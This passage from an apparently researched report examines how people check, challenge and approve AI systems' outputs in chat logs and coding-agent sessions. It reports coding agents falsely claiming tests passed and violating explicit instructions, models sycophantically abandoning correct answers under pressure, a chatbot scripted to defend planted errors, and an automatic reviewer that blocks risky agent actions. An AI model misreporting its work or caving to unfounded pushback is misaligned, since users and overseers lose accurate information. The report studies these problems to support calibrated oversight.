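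They also compared replies within the same conversation. Scrutiny appeared 2.9 points less likely after earlier scrutiny, but this method is biased when conversations are short. If a conversation has three replies and only the first is a check, the other two must be acceptances, so the check appears to have prevented further checks. In conversations with at least ten eligible replies, where the bias is smaller, scrutiny was 3.9 points more likely after earlier scrutiny. Correcting for the bias gave an increase of 7.6 points in conversations with at least five eligible replies, but that estimate is unstable.

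There is probably some carry-over, but it is small and doesn't necessarily come from a loss of trust. If our applicant asks for the source of the deadline and gets a vague reply, they may ask again because they still don't have it. To show that catching an error makes people warier, researchers would have to know which answers were wrong and whether later doubts concerned new claims.

### Why 8.7 and 28.7 per cent can both be right

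Much of the gap between Anthropic's 8.7 per cent and Biswas and Lin's 28.7 per cent arises because Anthropic's figure covers only checking facts, while Biswas and Lin's covers all checking and challenging. Anthropic also counted conversations while Biswas and Lin counted replies, but that difference alone would normally make Anthropic's rate the higher of the two.

A fairer comparison for Biswas and Lin's figure would be the share of Claude conversations in which users checked facts or questioned reasoning. That share must lie between 15.8 and 24.5 per cent.

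The denominators differ as well. Biswas and Lin left out replies to answers with nothing to check, whereas Anthropic kept every substantive conversation. Many conversations contain few facts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 responses from people's conversations with chatbots and found factual claims in only 12. The others mostly offered recommendations, emotional support or opinions on politics and morals. If the same share of Claude conversations contained factual claims, users would have checked facts in more than a third of those conversations. Biswas and Lin count recommendations as checkable too, which helps explain why three quarters of their replies were eligible.

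Long conversations can also make the rate per reply differ from the rate per conversation. In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, 90 have three eligible replies each and ten have 40 each. If users question 60 per cent of the answers in eight of the long conversations and none elsewhere, they question 28.7 per cent of all answers but only 8 per cent of conversations contain any questioning. Real scrutiny is much less concentrated than this. Still, ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat have a mean of 7.5 replies and a median of three, so a few long ones strongly affect a rate per reply.

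The users, assistants and classifiers also differ. The two figures are compatible, but neither confirms the other. We would need to apply both sets of labels to the same log to find out how much each difference matters.

### What students typed

*From Retrieval to Synthesis*, a study of students, gives much lower numbers because it counted particular phrases. It used the full ChatGPT histories donated by 36 undergraduates at one American university, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. The researchers searched for phrases they had noticed while reading a sample. "Are you sure" appeared six times and "wrong" appeared 80 times, so even "wrong" was in less than 1 per cent of messages. A phrase that students copied along with multiple-choice homework questions appeared 1,391 times.

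These counts are a minimum, because people can correct a chatbot without using any of the search terms. One chemical engineering student wrote "you forgot to include the density" and supplied the right equation. ChatGPT wrote "I apologize" 415 times, about five times as often as the word "wrong" appeared. Some of those apologies were for things it couldn't do, but others probably followed corrections that the search missed.

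The researchers also grouped the students' behaviour into five patterns. The rarest was testing whether an answer deserved trust, which seven of the 36 students did. Students often corrected a particular answer but rarely went on to question whether ChatGPT was reliable in general.

Some students may have doubted an answer and left without challenging it. One student looking for recent young-adult fiction got a detailed description of a novel that ChatGPT had made up. The student asked where to find it, and ChatGPT suggested bookshops or libraries. The student then asked one unrelated question and stopped. The researchers interpret such exits as an unspoken judgement about trust, but the student may equally have believed ChatGPT and gone to look for the book. A scrutiny rate would count the question about where to find the book as acceptance in either case.

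### Corrections and disagreement

At the other extreme, Liu and colleagues found feedback in most of the user replies they labelled by hand. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 conversations had feedback in the user's second message, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 43 of the 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of the 25 from the fifth onwards. Nearly all of this feedback was negative.

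These figures can't be used to estimate how often users doubt answers, because the feedback labels also cover requests such as labelling the axis of a chart. Liu and colleagues also took their LMSYS conversations from an earlier collection in which every example contained feedback. The WildChat conversations were a random sample, but there were only 34 of them.

Scrutiny probably rises over the course of a conversation because people who get what they want tend to leave, so the fifth message comes disproportionately from people still trying to fix something. Biswas and Lin's results support this explanation. In conversations with at least five eligible replies, they found that scrutiny stayed fairly level from beginning to end.

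Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that users pushed back more often when the assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed. Huang selected WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly disagreed or agreed with a view the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5 per cent pushed back after disagreement and 8.2 per cent after agreement. Pushing back included asking "are you sure?" as well as disputing the answer or insisting on one's own view. The disagreements were unusually explicit, and in a random sample of 50 the rate was 8 to 10 per cent.

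Whether users pushed back depended less on whether the assistant was right than on whether it agreed with them. After agreement, users pushed back 7.2 per cent of the time when a model judged the assistant correct and 12.2 per cent when it judged the assistant wrong. After disagreement, the figures were 19.3 and 23.8 per cent. The model's judgements are imperfect, and for disagreements "wrong" often meant that an objection or refusal was unwarranted. But the pattern suggests an assistant could lower its scrutiny rate considerably by agreeing with people more often.

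Huang mainly wanted to test whether language models can stand in for users, which would avoid the privacy problems of real logs. The main simulator pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time, whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed with the opinion the simulator was supposed to hold. It often disputed that opinion itself, because it was reacting to whether the claim was correct. Two Claude models came closer to the difference in real users' pushback rates after agreement and disagreement, but they pushed back far too often overall.

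### Which assistants the figures describe

Most of the conversations are old for this field. Three of the studies (Biswas and Lin, Liu and colleagues, and Huang) also used the same dataset, WildChat, so similar results would not independently confirm each other.

| Study | Period | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| *From Retrieval to Synthesis* | December 2022 to January 2024 | ChatGPT |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly 2023 models | Vicuna-13B in 54% of the LMSYS conversations; OpenAI models in WildChat |
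| Huang | April 2023 to July 2025 | OpenAI models in WildChat |
| Biswas and Lin | April 2023 to October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity |
| Anthropic | 20 to 26 January 2026 | Claude, versions not stated |

Replies from the students' ChatGPT often gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, and Vicuna-13B was a small research model that few people would choose today. Even the long-running collections are weighted towards earlier years, with only 233 of the 1,821 exchanges that Huang selected coming from 2025. Anthropic's sample is the most recent, but it covers a single week and probably overrepresents early adopters of AI.

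How often users question answers varies a great deal between models. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1 per cent of eligible answers from a version of GPT-3.5 released in January 2024 and 34.8 per cent of those from a version of GPT-4o released that November. In ShareChat, they questioned 37.6 per cent of answers from ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 32.5 per cent of answers from its other models. Biswas and Lin caution that different people used these models for different tasks. Users questioned the newer models more often even though those models were generally more capable, perhaps because people asked them harder questions.

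## How users of coding agents approve, interrupt and correct

Users of Claude's chat app questioned it less when it produced code or documents, perhaps because they checked the results elsewhere. Logs from coding agents can record more of that checking. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files, runs commands and tests programs inside the user's project, and its log lists these actions alongside the conversation.

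### What an agent's log adds

Suppose the office that runs our applicant's housing grant asks a programmer to correct the deadline on its website. The programmer gives the job to an agent, which asks for permission to run a command. The programmer approves the command, but interrupts when the agent starts to redesign the page. The programmer then deletes some of the agent's code and tells it to run the tests. The table matches events like these with the closest label for a chat reply.

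| Event in the log | Closest label | Why the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a permission prompt | Accepting | The user may have studied the command or not read it |
| Refusing a permission prompt or a plan | Challenging | The user may just prefer another approach |
| Interrupting the agent | Challenging | The user may be impatient, or may already have what they need |
| Editing, deleting or reverting the agent's code | Challenging | The user may have changed their mind about what they want |
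| Running tests | Checking | The agent may run them without being asked |

Users interrupt for particularly varied reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying a correction or missing technical context. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Only the first group clearly resembles challenging the agent, and it includes people who were just adding information.

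Edits can reveal doubts that users never type. Baumann and colleagues found that users in the SWE-chat sessions deleted 29.8 per cent of the code agents had written before committing the rest (saving it to the project's permanent history). In a manual review of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in the commit in any form. A scrutiny rate based on replies would miss a user who deletes a faulty function and moves on to the next request.

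Test runs are the closest thing to checking, but it matters who runs them. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 74,998 messages to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants built into programmers' editing software. Developers often asked the assistant to review code or inspect the running program instead of doing so themselves, so their checks depended on the assistant reporting accurately on its own work.

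### Why automatic approval and interruptions both rise

Anthropic also compared Claude Code users by experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full automatic approval, meaning Claude never waited for permission. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent among users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's message until it stops.

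Anthropic explains the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise, although the first suggests less oversight and the second more. Someone who approves actions one at a time can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. With automatic approval, they have to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

The default setting also explains part of the change. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed its settings, so new users approved actions one by one whether or not they distrusted the agent. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users discovering the setting and choosing what they had wanted from the start.

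The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret because it is measured per turn, and turns can contain different numbers of actions. If a new user interrupts 5 per cent of turns and each turn contains ten actions, the user interrupts once every 200 actions. An experienced user who interrupts 9 per cent of turns, with 18 actions in each, interrupts at the same rate per action. These action counts are invented, but automatic approval is meant to allow longer stretches of work, so the rate per turn could rise even if users were no more watchful.

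Experienced users may also have been different from the start, as discussed in "What else moves the scrutiny rate, and how to separate it out". The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because there was less to correct. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that turns recorded coding sessions into tasks for new agents, supports this explanation because better agents received far fewer corrections. However, those corrections came from a simulated user who could not interrupt an agent mid-turn.

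### What independent records show

The SWE-chat dataset lets outsiders examine this behaviour without relying on an AI company's totals. It collects sessions from developers who install a logging tool called Entire and publish the logs with their code. The tool also records whether a person or an agent wrote each committed line. By September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions.

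Baumann and colleagues found that users in the Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and, in another 45.7 per cent, pushed back after it had finished. The interruption rate is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The pushback rate can't be compared directly with the 28.7 per cent scrutiny rate in chat logs because the two are defined differently.

Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but in SWE-chat it asked in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted. The difference matters because an agent that asks before acting on a guess is honest about its uncertainty and may save the user from having to step in.

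Pushback also seems to be a poor guide to how carefully people inspect code. In 41 per cent of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, a style known as vibe coding. These users pushed back about as often as others but kept 65 per cent of the agent's code, compared with 56 per cent in sessions where the person and the agent both wrote code. An automated scanner found about three times as many new security weaknesses per committed line in the vibe-coded work.

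Baumann and colleagues point out that people may keep more code because it suits them better or because they examine it less. The security results make the second explanation more plausible, at least for faults that don't show when the program runs. Work on the visible parts of websites and apps had a pushback rate of 74 per cent, one of the highest of any topic. People can see a misplaced button, but they may never notice that a form lets an attacker into the database.

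Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with sessions that developers had published through another tool, SpecStory. They had a model search 20,574 sessions for breakdowns revealed by a developer's objection or correction. A second pass removed nearly half of the results because the logs didn't support them, leaving 16,118 breakdowns. Two reviewers judged 93 per cent of a sample of these to be genuine.

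In command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat, this method found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user turns, roughly a ninth of the pushback rate in SWE-chat. The releases differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. A breakdown can span several messages and requires clear evidence that the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, whereas each corrective message counts separately as pushback.

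Breakdowns per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but violations of explicit instructions and agents' false reports about their own work, such as saying that tests had passed when they had not, each made up a larger share of them. False reports accounted for 23 per cent of breakdowns over the whole period. They are especially bad for calibrated trust because users who delegate testing rely on them to decide what to check. A falling correction rate could therefore hide a growing share of the errors that are hardest to notice.

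Both datasets leave out some cases in which users rejected or corrected the agent's work. SWE-chat omits sessions in which the user abandoned all the agent's work, because its logging tool publishes a session only when the user commits something. Tang and colleagues count only objections that appear in the conversation, so they miss small errors that developers fix in the editor without telling the agent. The developers in both datasets also chose to make their logs public, and about 16 per cent of SWE-chat sessions come from the project that builds the logging tool.

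Recorded sessions can also help separate the agent's effect from the user's. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built a simulated user from a real session and had it work with a different agent. They told one agent to avoid the actions the real user had objected to and another to repeat them. The agent told to avoid them won 66.3 per cent of comparisons, which were based on success and how much steering the simulated user had to do. This suggests that the simulated users responded to what each agent did, but their replies scored only about 50 out of 100 for similarity to what the real users wrote.

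### Two readings of a 97 per cent approval rate

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click "approve" out of habit, but accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a well-calibrated user should approve nearly all of them.

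We can't tell from the approval rate which reading is right. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Users who refuse every dangerous request and 2.9 per cent of the others will approve 97 per cent overall, and so will users who refuse no dangerous requests and 3 per cent of the others. When dangerous requests are this rare, whether people notice them has almost no effect on the overall rate.

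The best evidence that users approve prompts out of habit comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, testers saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect if people gradually stopped reading them.

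The testers weren't working on their own projects, however, so they had little to lose. To judge how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, we also need to know how often they refused harmless ones. If they refused 3 per cent of them, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts in general, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8 overall and 0.2 after 50 prompts. They would then have had some ability to tell the two apart at first, but almost none by the end. If tired testers also refused fewer harmless commands, the decline would be smaller.

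Developers' accounts support both readings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them and 21 per cent that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so approving a routine request quickly does not necessarily mean that they would approve a dangerous one.

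Developers who barely read permission prompts may still read every line of the agent's code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent, not measurably lower than among the rest. Reviewing the code won't help, though, if a command has already deleted a file or exposed a password.

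Users are much less likely to approve plans. According to Anthropic, they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. This shows that they don't click "approve" on everything, but approving a plan is a different decision from approving a permission prompt. Even a user who trusts the agent completely can reject a plan because they would prefer another design. A permission prompt often shows a technical command whose consequences are harder to judge.

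To decide between the readings, we would need to know how often people working on their own projects refuse dangerous requests and how often they refuse harmless ones, with someone other than the user grading the danger. If refusals rose steeply with danger, the 97 per cent would mostly reflect safe requests, whereas habit would be the better explanation if they hardly changed. The time between a prompt and its approval would also help, since nobody can assess a long command in half a second.

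Anthropic has published data on real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic review. Manual approval evidently let some harmful actions through. But the data don't measure how many other harmful actions users refused, and users who chose manual approval may have been doing different work from those who chose automatic review.

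### After automatic review became the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate model now checks potentially damaging actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. In October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow. In the experiment with paid testers, automatic review blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation requests don't make people safe, but notes that automatic review would still have let the other 11 per cent through.

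The change may make users safer, but it removes most of this evidence about their trust. When Claude no longer asks for permission, the log has no approvals or refusals to count. The share of sessions without manual approval also jumps, although users don't necessarily trust the agent more. The remaining prompts appear mainly for users who keep manual approval or after the reviewing model has repeatedly blocked Claude. These prompts aren't typical, so their approval rate can't be compared with the old 97 per cent.

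The new default may also affect interruptions, edits and typed corrections, which are still available. People who can't refuse an action in advance may have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions could rise without any change in how closely people watch. An analyst comparing sessions from before and after August 2026 would need to separate them by approval setting. Even then, the people who switched back to manual approval would probably be more cautious than most.

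## Whether visible checking catches errors

The logs of chatbots and coding agents show how often users question an AI system, but not whether questioning it helps them. In the formula for accepted errors, e(1 − h·r), this benefit depends on r, the chance that someone who questions a wrong answer then rejects it. Researchers have studied this step by planting errors, surveying and observing users, and testing how models respond to doubt.

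### An assistant that defends its mistakes

The most direct evidence comes from the planted-error experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which 77 people from two universities worked with a chatbot that gave plausible but false information. They had 15 minutes for each task.

In a quiz, participants ranked 15 objects by how much each would help them survive on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot's moon ranking put a box of matches third, although the expert ranking puts it last. Participants also summarised an article about sneezing with a chatbot whose summaries included 11 factual errors. In another task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that gave 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. They could search the web only during the trip task.

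Everyone took the quiz with and without the chatbot, and their rankings were worse on average with it. For the other two tasks, Liu and colleagues counted how many planted errors remained in each person's final text. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and software grouped similar stretches of activity. Five patterns were associated with unusually high or low overreliance.

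| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task | Article and trip | No matching pattern | Read the task page carefully at the start |
| Consulting the chatbot | Quiz | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
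| Editing | Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating | Quiz | Paused, typed follow-up questions, then adopted the answer | Never seen |

A conversation log would miss most of this behavior, because copying, scrolling and editing produce no messages. Hesitating does produce messages, but it was associated with high overreliance. Nine participants showed this pattern, and they asked questions such as "Why are salt tablets useful?" and "But there is no air on the moon?" The first would count as checking and the second as challenging, so both would raise the scrutiny rate. One participant described discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

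A participant with low overreliance asked what conditions on the moon were like and how to use each object, then ranked the objects without further help. These questions would probably not count as scrutiny, because the participant was requesting information without disputing anything. The scrutiny rate would therefore put these two participants in the wrong order.

However, Liu and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors and justify them convincingly, so their experiment can't show how often an ordinary assistant would admit a mistake. They defend the design by arguing that real models also often stick to wrong answers. They also suggest that the hesitant participants failed to look for outside evidence, which seems unfair because the quiz was meant to be done without any.

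We can't calculate r from this experiment either, because Liu and colleagues don't report how many people questioned a planted error and then rejected it. They also say they have too little data to predict overreliance from behaviour.

### Whether people who trust less check more

The scrutiny rate would also be a poor guide to trust if people checked mainly out of habit. Pyae tested this by surveying 153 people from online technology communities, most of them frequent chatbot users. Respondents rated two statements from 1 to 5: "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it".

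The correlation between participants' ratings of trust and double-checking was 0.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. It would be clearly negative if trust reduced checking. About 67 per cent of participants agreed that they double-check the answers, and 37 per cent that they trust them. Some described doing both, including one who usually trusted the chatbot but always checked its response.

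This result does not rule out a modest link between trust and checking. Pyae measured each with one question, and imprecise measures make correlations look weaker than they are. If each question had a reliability of 0.6, for example, a true correlation of −0.3 would appear as about −0.18. The original interval just excludes −0.18. But when Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, and the new interval, from −0.28 to 0.04, includes −0.18.

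The sample is also narrow. Four fifths of the participants were under 35, 70 per cent were students, and three quarters worked in or studied computing or engineering. People with that background may well have learned to check their tools routinely.

If the result holds more widely, the scrutiny rate would partly measure how many careful people use the product, so researchers could not infer distrust from a high rate or growing trust from a falling one. The rate might even rise with trust, because people who felt comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong tended to trust it slightly more (a correlation of 0.22). That correlation was weaker, and could be due to chance, when Pyae compared the rank order of the answers.

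But the survey compares people with each other, while calibrated trust concerns how one person treats different answers. Suppose one applicant trusts chatbots a great deal and another hardly at all, but both check every deadline and no definitions. Their trust is unrelated to how much they check, yet both choose sensibly what to check. Pyae's participants seem to make such distinctions. When asked what they always verify, 68 per cent chose factual content and 37 per cent chose creative ideas.

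Habitual checking can protect people from errors without indicating how much they trust the AI. Someone who compares every date with the official notice will catch wrong dates whether or not they had any doubts.

### Checks that leave no trace in the chat

The applicant who opens the official notice also leaves the conversation to do so, as most people seem to when they check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. The survey listed seven ways to verify a chatbot's answer. The most common were searching online, reviewing the sources that the AI provided and seeing what other people had said online. Asking the AI how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were among the least common.

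Of the seven methods, only asking for the AI's confidence would appear as a message that questions the answer. The list left out asking the chatbot for a source and telling it that it was wrong, so we can't tell what share of all checking is typed to the chatbot. Still, the order suggests that the scrutiny rate misses the checks people use most. Those checks are also better in principle, because a search can turn up evidence the model didn't have.

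Survey results vary too widely for us to estimate how much to add for this missing activity. Only 14 of the 1,000 Americans said they always verified answers. Of the 192 participants in the German-language survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38 per cent said they always did, 51 per cent selectively and 11 per cent never. Ryser and colleagues also cite a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66 per cent of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

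The questions and samples differ, but some people also misjudge their own habits. Several participants in Ryser and colleagues' study claimed to verify everything while admitting that they accepted the chatbot's summaries uncritically. The researchers suggest comparing such claims with chat logs. That would expose some contradictions, but a user who checks everything on Google can leave the same log as one who checks nothing.

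In *Vibe Visualizing*, researchers watched novices make charts with ChatGPT. The novices tried to verify their data only three times in 60 sessions, yet 26 sessions produced a chart that was hard or impossible to use, a factually wrong conclusion, or both. The participants had no personal stake in the charts, which may partly explain why they checked so little.

ChatGPT gave users little reason to be suspicious. It didn't identify a problem with any of the 42 charts it produced that the researchers rated as unusable or less usable. In 30 cases it suggested an improvement, but only as an option.

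Some of the charts could mislead people even though their numbers were correct. Two participants got line charts of film budgets and revenues that looked nearly identical but showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT averaged each year's figures in one and summed them in the other. To notice this, a user would have to ask how ChatGPT had combined the data.

Complaining about a visible fault didn't reliably help either. Participants tried 16 times to make a cluttered chart readable, and 11 attempts failed. One participant who asked for a small adjustment said it had wrecked the entire chart. Complaining about clutter is different from doubting a fact, but it shows that a log can record a user's objection even when the result doesn't improve.

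### Errors that don't look wrong

Many people decide what to check by whether an answer looks wrong. One of Ryser and colleagues' participants wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". That saves time, but it catches errors only if wrong answers look different from right ones.

Warren and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or medicine, and had to look at it for at least 30 seconds. Half the versions were wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, recommended starting a blood pressure drug at five times the dose given in the right one. On average, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63.

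The difference is about 0.16 standard deviations. If we treat this as a rough estimate of d′, users who questioned 10 per cent of right answers would question only about 13 per cent of wrong ones. This probably understates how well individuals can tell right answers from wrong ones, because the ratings also reflect differences between people and nobody could look anything up. But it suggests that reading an answer carefully is not enough for users to know which answers to check.

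Some screenshots also showed a label for the chatbot's confidence, which Warren and colleagues had assigned at random. Participants rated answers labelled high confidence 3.77 on average and those labelled low confidence 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. If an assistant always labelled its right answers high confidence and its wrong ones low, the two effects together would separate their ratings by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Accurate confidence labels would therefore help, though not by much in this form.

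When Warren and colleagues revealed that the answer was wrong, trust fell sharply, by an average of 1.4 points, among people who had seen a confidence signal. These people could adjust their trust when given evidence, but the answer itself contained very little evidence that it was wrong.

### Why "Are you sure?" is weak evidence

A user who can't judge an answer may ask the assistant to confirm it. But the reply comes from the same model with the same information, so it isn't a useful second opinion. If the model mistook last year's notice for this year's, it can make the same mistake again.

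Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested the effect of such a request on seven models from four companies. For each model, they selected exam questions that it answered the same way every time, some correctly and some incorrectly. A scripted user then asked the model, up to three times, to double-check its answer. Depending on the model, this changed between 3 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers and between 0 and 21 per cent of the right ones.

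Suppose an assistant gets 10 per cent of answers wrong. In the most favourable case these ranges allow, it changes 40 per cent of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, so an answer it keeps when questioned is still wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If it changes only 3 per cent of its wrong answers, confirmation is almost worthless, because the chance of error falls from 10 to about 9.7 per cent.

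A changed answer isn't clear evidence that the original was wrong either. A model at the top of both ranges would change 40 of the 100 wrong answers in every 1,000 and 189 of the 900 right ones, so more than four in five of the answers it changed would have been correct. This is the worst case the two ranges allow, since the highest figures may belong to different models.

Asking a model again may work better in ordinary use than in the study by Basta and colleagues, which left out questions that a model answered inconsistently. On such questions, a second answer that differs from the first could reveal the model's uncertainty. Asking "What is your source?" is better than asking "Are you sure?", provided that the user opens the source.

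### Models that give in

Challenging an answer puts more pressure on the assistant than asking it to check. In the same experiment, the scripted user also pushed for a particular answer, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one. The user claimed expertise, cited a textbook or simply insisted, but never gave an argument the model could assess.

When the user was wrong, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 gave up their correct answers in at most 25 per cent of conversations. Three small models from the French company Mistral did so in 53 to 81 per cent, a DeepSeek model in 55 to 97 per cent, and Meta's Llama 3.3 in 96 to 100 per cent. All the models except the two GPT-6 versions also accepted at least 79 per cent of valid corrections. Llama gave in to nearly every user, so its agreement was not evidence of who was right.

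The GPT-6 models were better at telling good corrections from bad ones, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8, compared with less than 0.9 for the Mistral and DeepSeek models. Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling when the user was right. More forceful wording made little difference, and models were usually most likely to give in at the first challenge.

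This matters for system A, the imaginary assistant whose users question 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones out of every 1,000. Suppose users propose a wrong answer each time they question a right one, and believe the assistant when it backs down. If it backs down a quarter of the time, they lose about 23 right answers. If it backs down three quarters of the time, they lose about 68. Adding the 20 errors that nobody questioned brings the total to about 88 wrong answers per 1,000, even if users reject every error they question, compared with 100 if they had questioned nothing.

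That calculation attributes to the assistant some mistakes that users would have made anyway. An applicant who is convinced that the deadline is the 7th may ignore an assistant that correctly insists on the 14th. But the assistant's disagreement at least gives the applicant a reason to check the date again.

A report by UNESCO and University College London, launched in November 2026 and described in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), suggests that the problem is common. The researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and pushed back on the answers. All 15 gave up a significant share of them, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't give results for each model, so readers can't tell how the assistant they use behaved.

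Illingworth then ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in 27 conversations about three false climate claims. None changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept calling the claims false, but the free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, usually after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The test is too small to rank the products, though it fits the finding that models differ a great deal.

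Telling a model to be firmer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Basta and colleagues instructed three models to change an answer only if the evidence or a fresh look supported the change. When a user claimed expertise, the instruction reduced the share of conversations in which Llama gave up a right answer from 97 to 11 per cent, but it also reduced the share of valid corrections Llama accepted from 99 to 38 per cent. The instruction did not clearly improve judgement in the other two, a GPT-6 model and the smallest Mistral model.

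Liu and colleagues' chatbot talked users out of justified doubts, whereas these models agreed with unjustified doubts. Training can encourage this tendency towards sycophancy. In both cases, the user checked or challenged the answer and ended up with a false belief. Some users have learned to be wary of easy agreement. One of Pyae's participants found it suspicious when a chatbot apologised and changed its position without proper reasoning.

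### Corrections that users miss

Even when an assistant corrects a mistake, the user has to notice the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how models respond to false statements in users' messages. In its prompts, imaginary students and professors mentioned a false claim while asking for search terms or papers about it. Seven models pushed back in 65 per cent of their responses, often indirectly or with praise mixed in. They were more likely to push back when the user asked directly whether the statement was true.

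The researchers then showed such responses to 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's response to them. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. After one, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 47 per cent of the time, and German speakers 44 per cent. After an indirect correction, both groups did so about 29 per cent of the time.

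Among the Chinese speakers, the only responses that reliably lowered ratings were those that began with agreement and then disagreed indirectly. This group had more education on average than the others, but the study doesn't establish why it reacted differently.

Length may be part of the problem. The responses averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any disagreement. Participants were also looking for search terms, so they had no particular reason to watch for a correction.

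Someone who has just asked "Are you sure about the 14th?" is more likely to notice when the assistant changes the date. The study also concerns corrections of the user's mistakes, not the assistant's own. It is therefore only indirect evidence about r, and probably overstates the problem after a direct question. But our applicant could still miss a correction if the assistant wrote three paragraphs about the application and mentioned near the end that some sources give an earlier deadline.

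### A button that checks the evidence

A product can make checking easier by giving users a tool for it. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State tested this with 477 people who believed they were trying out an AI health assistant. Each participant asked the assistant one question and got a false answer, such as the claim that ginger could treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

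Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer, and some of them had to click it while the rest could choose. Another group had no way to verify the answer. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could choose clicked it.

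People who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, so their lower trust doesn't prove that the button caused it. The required button is a fairer test because participants couldn't choose whether to use it, but McVerry doesn't give separate results for that group. All the answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether the button helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or made them doubt whatever they checked.

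The result still supports the view that checks work better when they use evidence from outside the conversation. However, the scrutiny rate would not reflect this benefit, because clicking a button isn't a reply.

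## What else moves the scrutiny rate, and how to separate it out

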